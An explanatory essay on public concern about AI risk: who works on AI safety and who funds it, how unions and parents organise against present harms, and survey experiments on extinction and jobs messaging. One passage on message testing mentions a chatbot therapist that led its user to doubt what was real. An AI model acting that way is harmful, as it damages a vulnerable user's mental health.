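In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that a contractor working for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers take-home wages of between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture. In 2024, 97 Kenyan data workers and content moderators wrote to President Biden that their conditions amounted to "modern day slavery". Their demands were about pay, mental health and the right to organise. They described the dangers of their existing jobs and wrote little about what AI might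 become.

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, surveyed 160 American data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Even among these workers, whose job is to train AI, more believed they were training it to replace other people's jobs (52%) than their own (36%). Far more (86%) were concerned about meeting their financial responsibilities. The union hopes to recruit these workers, so it isn't a neutral pollster, and 160 people can't represent an industry spread over dozens of countries.

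Some data workers have come to distrust the product as well. In November 2025 a dozen people who rate AI answers told the *Guardian* that they now urged friends and family not to use generative AI, because they had seen how often it was wrong and how quickly companies wanted its answers checked. Like MacKenzie's missile engineers, they had seen how the work was done. But the newspaper was looking for raters with this view, and raters who are happy with chatbots are less newsworthy.

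So far, where people live or work is a fairly good guide to what they worry about but a poor guide to how much they worry. The Tucson resident worries about water, the Filipino office worker about her wages and the Kenyan labeller about what he has to read. Having one of these worries implies little about whether someone has the others or worries about catastrophic risk. A better test would be to survey people at measured distances from a planned data centre, before construction and again a few years after opening, with separate questions about the building, their jobs and AI itself. If living beside a data centre makes people more afraid of AI, answers to the questions about AI itself should change most among the nearest residents.

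## Who acts on AI risk, and does making it feel closer bring in more people?

The Tucson residents who objected to a data centre could complain to the city council, which had to vote on the project. People who fear that AI will escape human control have no equivalent body to complain to. The people who do the most about that fear are a small group who work on it for a living.

### The people who work on AI safety

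In September 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked in areas such as policy and advocacy. These estimates rely on lists of known organisations, so they miss many university researchers and Chinese groups. But even if the true figure were three times as high, the field would have had only about as many people as Anthropic.

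The field looks much bigger if you count papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026. Many of the newer authors are probably ordinary machine-learning researchers whose topic has become popular. The most common safety topic was interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, which also attracts people with no particular fear of catastrophe.

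The United States and China lead AI safety research as well as AI development. ETO's *AI safety*, a Georgetown University observatory's count of English-language safety articles, found that 21% of those published from 2019 to 2024 had an author based in the United States and 12% had one based in China. Among highly cited articles, the shares were 30% and 16%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports, though, that authors at Chinese institutions are less prominent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole.

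Some of the best recent figures on who wants to join the field come from MATS, a research fellowship that takes about 120 people at a time. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 applications for summer 2026. In the previous round, 28% of applicants were educated to doctoral level and 36% to master's level, and only 2% had not been to college. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, also from MATS, reports that among summer applicants whose gender MATS recorded, 67% were men and 31% were women, up from 24% three rounds earlier.

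Knowing people in the field seems to help newcomers get into AI safety. MATS (2026) found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more strongly linked to selection than any other kind of reference. People also tend to move from one fellowship to the next. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found 13 who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme. Someone who has managed a hospital for twenty years has a harder time getting in, because fellowships mostly select for research skills and employers want managers who already know the field.

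About 80% of MATS alumni now work in AI safety or security, according to *Applying to MATS*. That figure may be too high, since successful alumni are the most likely to stay in touch, and MATS acknowledges this bias in its own alumni survey. Many fellows also learn from mentors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The discussion of a *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes a remark that most fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". A graduate who enters the field out of fear of AI may therefore end up at a frontier AI company, with the same kind of shares as Dana.

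The field's leaders are far more worried than most AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That was about five times the usual median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. The leaders also expected artificial general intelligence by about 2033. They are close to AI risk in that they think the technology is near and know the arguments about it, but they have no more to lose from a catastrophe than anyone else.

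Very few people provide most of the money for AI safety. The 2025 grants listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to roughly $570 million, with some double counting. More than 70% came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of the $63 million in grants that another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main round this year. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and invested early in Anthropic, is paying for the rest.

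When Coefficient Giving invests in an AI company, it normally gives the shares to a malaria charity so that it won't profit from the policies it supports.

### People who organise against present harms

Groups that organise against present harms usually have a more direct stake. In 2023 about 11,500 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. That is ten times the number of people who worked full time on AI safety in 2025. Under the contract the writers won, studios couldn't require them to use AI and couldn't treat AI as the author of a script. Film and television actors also went on strike that year and won rules on consent and payment for digital copies of themselves.

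Authors and artists have mostly fought the use of their work as training data. In October 2024 the composer Ed Newton-Rex, who had quit Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work, published a statement against unlicensed training that tens of thousands of people signed. Three authors also sued Anthropic on behalf of other writers, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

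Parents have organised over the risks chatbots pose to children. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son took his own life. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old died. Parents from both families testified to a Senate committee the following month, and in October California passed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots.

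Campaigns about catastrophic risk attract different kinds of members. PauseAI, founded in 2023, wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. It has organised protests in several countries, but a 2025 demonstration outside Google DeepMind's London office drew only a few dozen people.

| Group | What members could lose | What they work on |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriters and actors | Pay, credit and control of their own likeness | The same losses |
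| Authors and artists | Income from work that companies copy or replace | Permission and payment for training |
| Bereaved parents | They have already lost a child | Protecting other people's children |
| Neighbours of data centres | Quiet, clean air, water and cheap power | Particular buildings |
| AI safety researchers and PauseAI | The same as everyone else | Mostly catastrophic risk |

The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation for this pattern in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People can benefit from a successful campaign without joining it, so large groups with a shared interest often fail to organise. Small groups do better when each member has a lot at stake. Extinction is an extreme case, since preventing it would benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to help.

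If Olson is right, a movement against catastrophic risk has to offer its members something besides a lower risk. AI safety research offers a salary, interesting problems and colleagues who share the worry. The bereaved parents fit his theory less well, because a law can't undo their loss and most of the children it might protect are strangers.

### Is catastrophic risk a worry for comfortable people?

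Kate Crawford, who studies AI's effects on society, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. She suggested that the greatest threat to them might be a machine that would dominate them, but said that people who already faced discrimination were under threat from AI now.

The bioethicist Nancy Jecker and her colleagues made a similar argument in 2024. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports that Jecker thinks most technology workers needn't worry that a sexist algorithm will deny them a loan or a racist one will deny them parole. She is most concerned about "what's not being said and where the spotlight isn't". Her group also accuses technology leaders of knowing that fear of a distant disaster can hide the harm AI does now.

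Most of this argument holds even if everyone is sincere. People notice the dangers that could reach them. A well-paid engineer may find it hard to imagine an algorithm ruining his life except in a catastrophe that affects everyone. People like him also have money, jobs at AI companies and access to ministers, so they can set the agenda around their own fears. Governments then hold summits about extinction while a prisoner whom a faulty algorithm rated as dangerous is still waiting for a review.

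The make-up of the AI safety field fits this description fairly well. Its applicants are mostly men, few lack a degree, and most of the funding comes from two technology fortunes. But men made up an even larger share of the AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey than of MATS applicants. The field may have this make-up mainly because it recruits from machine learning.

Technology workers are also more exposed to present harms than the argument implies. Programmers, for example, have good reason to worry about their own jobs.

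Comfort seems to explain who can afford to work on catastrophic risk better than it explains who worries about it. In Pew's survey, the public was more likely than the experts to expect major harm from AI, though the experts probably had higher incomes. This isn't a perfect test, because the question wasn't only about extinction.

We also can't tell whether a belief is true from who holds it. *Big bang, low bar* criticizes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk purely hypothetical. An airline wouldn't ignore a possible wing fault just because it had never caused a crash. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. We can't infer from this how likely an AI catastrophe is, but a hypothetical danger can still deserve some attention.

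Other researchers reject the choice between present and future harms. The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* argues that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could combine to lock in extreme inequality. On this view, a biased parole algorithm is both a present harm and an early example of society handing decisions to systems it can't properly check.

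The critics' most testable claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found this largely unsupported, because attention to present harms had held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. But this is weak evidence, since interest in every aspect of AI has grown since ChatGPT came out, and present harms might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

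### What happens when people read about extinction?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim with three online experiments in 2024. The experiments had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

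Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. In the third experiment, which measured all three, every group, including the one that had just read about extinction, rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones and rated present harms as more likely. The two kinds of harm scored about the same on impact.

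The table shows how the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks changes that are unlikely to be due to chance, after adjusting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
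| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people take existential harm more seriously, and in February it did the same for present harm. The only hint that it distracted people from present harm was a 0.42-point fall in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and didn't reappear in June's larger sample.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people dismiss present harms. However, participants rated each harm separately, so they could give high scores to everything. A minister with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose which harms to address. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential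 plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that are already well documented.

The ratings also don't quite measure worry. Someone can think extinction is much less likely than misinformation and still lose more sleep over it.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Extinction might worry more people if it felt less remote. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life after some event. The system asks about their circumstances, writes an opening that fits them and suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

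Ashkinaze and colleagues tested it on two risks other than AI. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, participants imagined a 14-month wait to see a medical specialist after cuts to American science funding. In the second, with 894 people, participants imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily life. Some participants instead read an expert-written text on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

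Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's text did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The average story-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of the people who read the text. The effects were more than twice as large when story-writers were compared with people who did unrelated writing.

The effects on policy views were much less consistent. The stories raised support for protecting satellites by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's text did. They raised support for science funding by only 0.16 more than the expert's text and 0.10 more than unrelated writing, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. They also changed how they measured attitudes between the experiments, which makes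 the two results harder to compare.

In the science experiment, the stories changed the views of people who knew little about science funding but had almost no effect on those who knew more. If the same is true of AI, personal stories should influence views about loss of control, which most people have rarely considered, more than views about jobs. But extinction is hard to turn into this kind of story, because the stories show small disruptions to an ordinary day, such as a delayed appointment or a dead phone, and extinction would end ordinary life. Making a threat seem nearer also doesn't reliably make people care more. In the earlier experiment, only a distant forecast raised worry about jobs.

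### Would other messages work better?

Campaigners could instead talk about harms that already feel close. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

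Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth. Mental health also scored poorly, largely because of one message about a chatbot that worked well as a therapist until its user began to doubt what was real. The other two mental health messages were chosen as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

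The test had no separate theme for relationships. The evidence on that topic comes from a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, the campaign agency Blue State, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advocates policies on new technology. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want a public movement to demand regulation. They therefore have a reason to find a message that works, but no obvious reason to favour one about jobs over one about extinction.

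The test's design limits its conclusions more than their motives do. Participants had to reject some messages even if they found all of them persuasive, so the lowest-scoring theme might still persuade many people. Choosing a message on a screen also doesn't show that someone would write to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw their own job as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain, so the most compelling theme could lead people to take a class instead of protesting.

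### Why worry rarely turns into action

In the five-country survey, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet in various polls, around 60% have said they are concerned about AI escaping human control. People can worry about many more problems than they have time to act on. A parent who fears superintelligence may have to pay a mortgage and care for a sick father first.

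Far fewer people take even easy action on AI risk than say they are worried about it. More than 100,000 people have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. That is a lot for a petition about AI, and its supporters range from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But if 60% of American adults are concerned about losing control of AI, that is more than 150 million people in one country.

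More demanding forms of action exclude many people who would like to help. MATS has room for only about one in 18 applicants. Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy's private funds are for people giving more than $100,000, and that Coefficient Giving is looking for donors who can give over $250,000 a year. Signing an open letter is easier, and in July more AI company employees signed the one on slowing AI development than there were people in the entire safety field in the 2025 count.

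People also need a reason to think that acting will make a difference. The screenwriters could withhold scripts that the studios needed. A nurse who fears extinction has nothing comparable to withhold from an AI company. She could vote for a candidate who promises strict AI rules, but hers would be one vote among millions, and she might disagree with the candidate about everything else.

*Voice and Equality* (1995), by the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, gives three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. The last reason may matter a good deal for AI. Unions already had lists of members to call on when AI threatened their work, and AI safety groups recruit heavily at universities, especially among computer science students. Few people have asked nurses to get involved, so nurses may be missing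 from the field because nobody recruited them, not because they feel safe.

News about a harm that people can easily imagine seems to prompt some of them to look for a response. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero for years, despite open letters and summits about extinction, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported the Raines' lawsuit. The researchers hope that anger about children and jobs will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

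Campaigns about AI's present harms could also reduce the risk of losing control of it if they win rules such as independent testing of new models or legal liability for the harm models cause. But people who join a campaign to protect their children may be satisfied once chatbots are safer for children. California's law on companion chatbots does little to stop a company from training a model it can't control.
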